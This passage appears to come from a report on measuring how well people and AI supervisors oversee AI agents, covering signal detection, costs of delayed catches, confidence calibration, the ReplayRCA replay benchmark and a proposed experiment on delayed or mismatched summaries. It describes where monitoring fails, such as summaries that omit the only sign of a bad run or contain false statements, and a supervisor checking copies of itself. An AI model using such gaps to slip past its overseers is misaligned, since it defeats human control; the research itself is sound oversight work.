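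If that reluctance is the only problem, an instruction to flag more runs might solve it. With the same sensitivity of 1.83, reviewers of summaries who lowered their threshold until they caught 12 bad runs would raise about five false alarms, fewer than the reviewers of traces raised. But this assumes that every bad run's summary contains some sign of trouble. When a summary leaves out the only sign, reviewers can't tell the bad run from a good one, and lowering their threshold catches it only by flagging good runs too.

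The 0.3 difference in sensitivity could also be due to chance. If the two sets of judgements were independent, its standard error would be about 0.5.

### How costs and delay change the ranking

Neither accuracy nor *d'* takes account of how much each mistake costs. Suppose a miss costs 10 units and a false alarm costs 1:

- Full traces cost 8 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 88.
- Summaries cost 11 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 112.

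Traces are now the better choice, and remain so as long as a miss is weighted more than twice as heavily as a false alarm. The result also depends on how common bad runs are. If only 2 runs in 100 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the weighted error total would be about 18 for traces and about 13 for summaries, because the extra false alarms with traces would outweigh the extra misses with summaries.

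These sums assume that every catch comes in time. Traces take longer to read, so suppose that four of the 12 catches with traces come too late to prevent any harm, compared with one of the nine with summaries. Each late catch then costs as much as a miss:

| | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every catch in time | 88 | 112 |
| Late catches prevent nothing | 128 | 122 |
| Late catches prevent half the harm | 108 | 117 |

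The delay reverses the ranking, even though the reviewers' judgements are the same. Reviewers now fail to prevent the harm in 12 of the 20 bad runs with either kind of record, so summaries rank higher because they produce fewer false alarms, no matter how harmful a miss is. But if a late catch still prevents half the harm, traces rank higher again. Summaries rank higher only when a late catch leaves more than 8 of the 10 units of harm.

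A reviewer's alarm counts as timely only if a stop command sent when it was raised would have reached the agent before the harm became irreversible. An experimenter therefore needs to know both times for each harm.

### When confidence is a useful warning

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often people are right. When overseers say they are 90% sure, they should be right nine times out of ten. One common measure is the Brier score:

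Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an overseer's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For example, three overseers might each judge six runs out of ten correctly. The first is always 90% sure and scores 0.33. The second is always 60% sure and scores 0.24. The third is 90% sure of the six correct judgements and 50% sure of the four wrong ones, and scores 0.11.

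The overseer who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a manager could not use that figure to decide which runs to check again. The manager could use the last overseer's doubts to find the four mistakes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study lost this kind of useful doubt when they used the new interface. That study and Dissanayake's recorded confidence on rating scales, which can show whether people feel less sure when they are wrong. Rating scales cannot show calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

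The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, a variant of SAGAT, records both people's answers during a freeze and how confident they are in them. In one study cited by Moens and colleagues, people who rated their own awareness highly were more confident in their answers but less accurate.

### Replaying a run to score an intervention

Even a timely alarm helps only if the overseer responds correctly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests the overseer's response by rerunning the agent's work from the moment of the intervention. The overseers are AI models, which the paper calls supervisors, and the agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop.

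The supervisor sees the run so far before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an e-mail. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it may intervene only once per run and does not know whether the run will fail. To score an intervention, the software:

1. Restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen action, and checks that every earlier result is reproduced.
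2. Carries out the supervisor's replacement and lets the same agent continue by itself, five times.
3. Does the same with the agent's original action, five times.
4. Subtracts the second success rate from the first.

The comparison with the original action matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

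In one failed run, the agent should have e-mailed a customer about compensation, but the message was missing or incomplete. Several of the models that later looked for the mistake replaced the e-mail, which raised the agent's success from one in five continuations to all five. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and success fell from three in five continuations to none.

Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 had originally failed and 25 had succeeded. The gain is the average rise in the success rate on the 62 failed runs. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention.

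| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms | Gain on failing runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points | 18.1 |

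DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's interventions prevented significantly more failures than GPT-6.1 Sol's, although the two models had identical hits and false alarms and would score the same under signal detection theory. Both models intervened in every failing run, and the difference in failures prevented came from when they intervened and what they changed.

Thirteen models also diagnosed the 62 failed runs afterwards, given the complete record and told that each run had failed. The best, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points in this test, 14.5 more than it did live. The other three models that took both tests showed no reliable difference between the two.

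GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early in live runs. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake. Experiments that tell people a run has failed may also overestimate how well those people would oversee live runs.

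### What AI supervisors show about people

Canale and Soulis tested only AI supervisors, which differ from human ones in relevant ways. The supervisor had to approve an average of 17 actions per run, and the models wrote roughly 1,000 to 8,700 tokens (pieces of words) for each. A person asked to do this over many runs would probably start to skim. But a person may also know things that are not in the record, such as that a customer has already called to complain.

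The supervisor may also have been too similar to the agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the supervisor and also produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was mostly supervising another copy of itself. This may have helped it predict how the agent would react to an intervention, or it may have made it miss the same errors the agent missed.

The test also did not include delays or summaries, because the agent waited for each decision and the supervisor saw the full run so far. All the runs came from one simulated shop, and most of the failures involved late deliveries or product recalls. An employer therefore cannot use the results to estimate how many failures a human overseer would prevent.

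The scoring method could work for people, though. An experimenter could record a person's replacement action and replay it in the same way, provided the environment can be restored. That is often impossible with records of real work, because actions such as e-mailing a customer can't be undone. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes first checking whether replay of each recorded decision is possible, degraded or impossible, and which evidence is missing.

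### An experiment on delay and mismatch

To find out how late and incomplete information affect overseers, experimenters would need to vary them separately and in combination. People could oversee an agent in a simulated office like the one in ReplayRCA, with these variations:

- **Delay.** Updates arrive immediately or five minutes late. Everyone gets the same number of updates, so that lateness is not confused with infrequency.
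- **State model.** People see a written summary, a digital twin that shows current orders and stock, or the raw evidence. The raw evidence is the control, and consists of the full trace and the shop's own records.
- **Mismatch.** The summary or twin is accurate, leaves out one of the agent's actions, or contains one false statement.

The raw evidence has no planted mismatch, so it needs only two conditions, one for each delay. The summary and the twin need six each, for a total of 14. Each run should appear in every condition, shown to different people each time, so that a hard run doesn't make one display look worse than another. Some good runs also need mismatches, such as a harmless action missing from the display, because otherwise a mismatch would be a sign that the run was bad.

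The experimenters would use all four measurements. They would check each summary and twin against the complete record. They would freeze half of the runs to question the overseer and leave the rest uninterrupted, in case the freezes affect decisions. They would also record when overseers intervene and replay each intervention. Before revealing the outcome, they would ask overseers for the probability that their judgement is correct.

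Together, the measurements could show where oversight fails. If delay reduces the gain from interventions but not the number of hits, people still recognise bad runs but act too late. If a false statement lowers the number of hits but leaves confidence unchanged, people have no warning that they should check.

The experiment would need about 2,400 judgements of bad runs, or about 170 in each of its 14 conditions, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 45%. It would need more if each person judged several runs, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Planted mismatches should be fairly rare, since people who meet one in every third report will check far more carefully than they would at work. A smaller trial comparing raw evidence, accurate summaries and summaries with an omission would need six conditions and about 1,000 judgements of bad runs.

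Nobody appears to have run this experiment with people who oversee AI agents, though a systematic search might find one. Grunde-McLaughlin's and Dissanayake's participants reviewed agents' work without deliberate delay. Hall's underwater trial varied the delay, the display and the accuracy of the vehicle's controller, but its participants steered the vehicle themselves.

In Garland and Endsley's volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a closer precedent for supervision, an experiment in a simulated nuclear control room in Halden, Norway. Six staff members monitored the plant through an alarm list and a graphical overview. For some periods, the experimenters stopped updating the list but kept the overview live. They froze the simulation at intervals, asked the staff whether various readings had risen or fallen, and scored the answers as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

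Across all six people, the frozen list made little difference. For the three with the most relevant knowledge, the average awareness score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect, when the list started updating again. Collier and Follesø had not expected this and suggest that two live displays may have given these people too much to take in. With only three people, the drop could also be due to chance.
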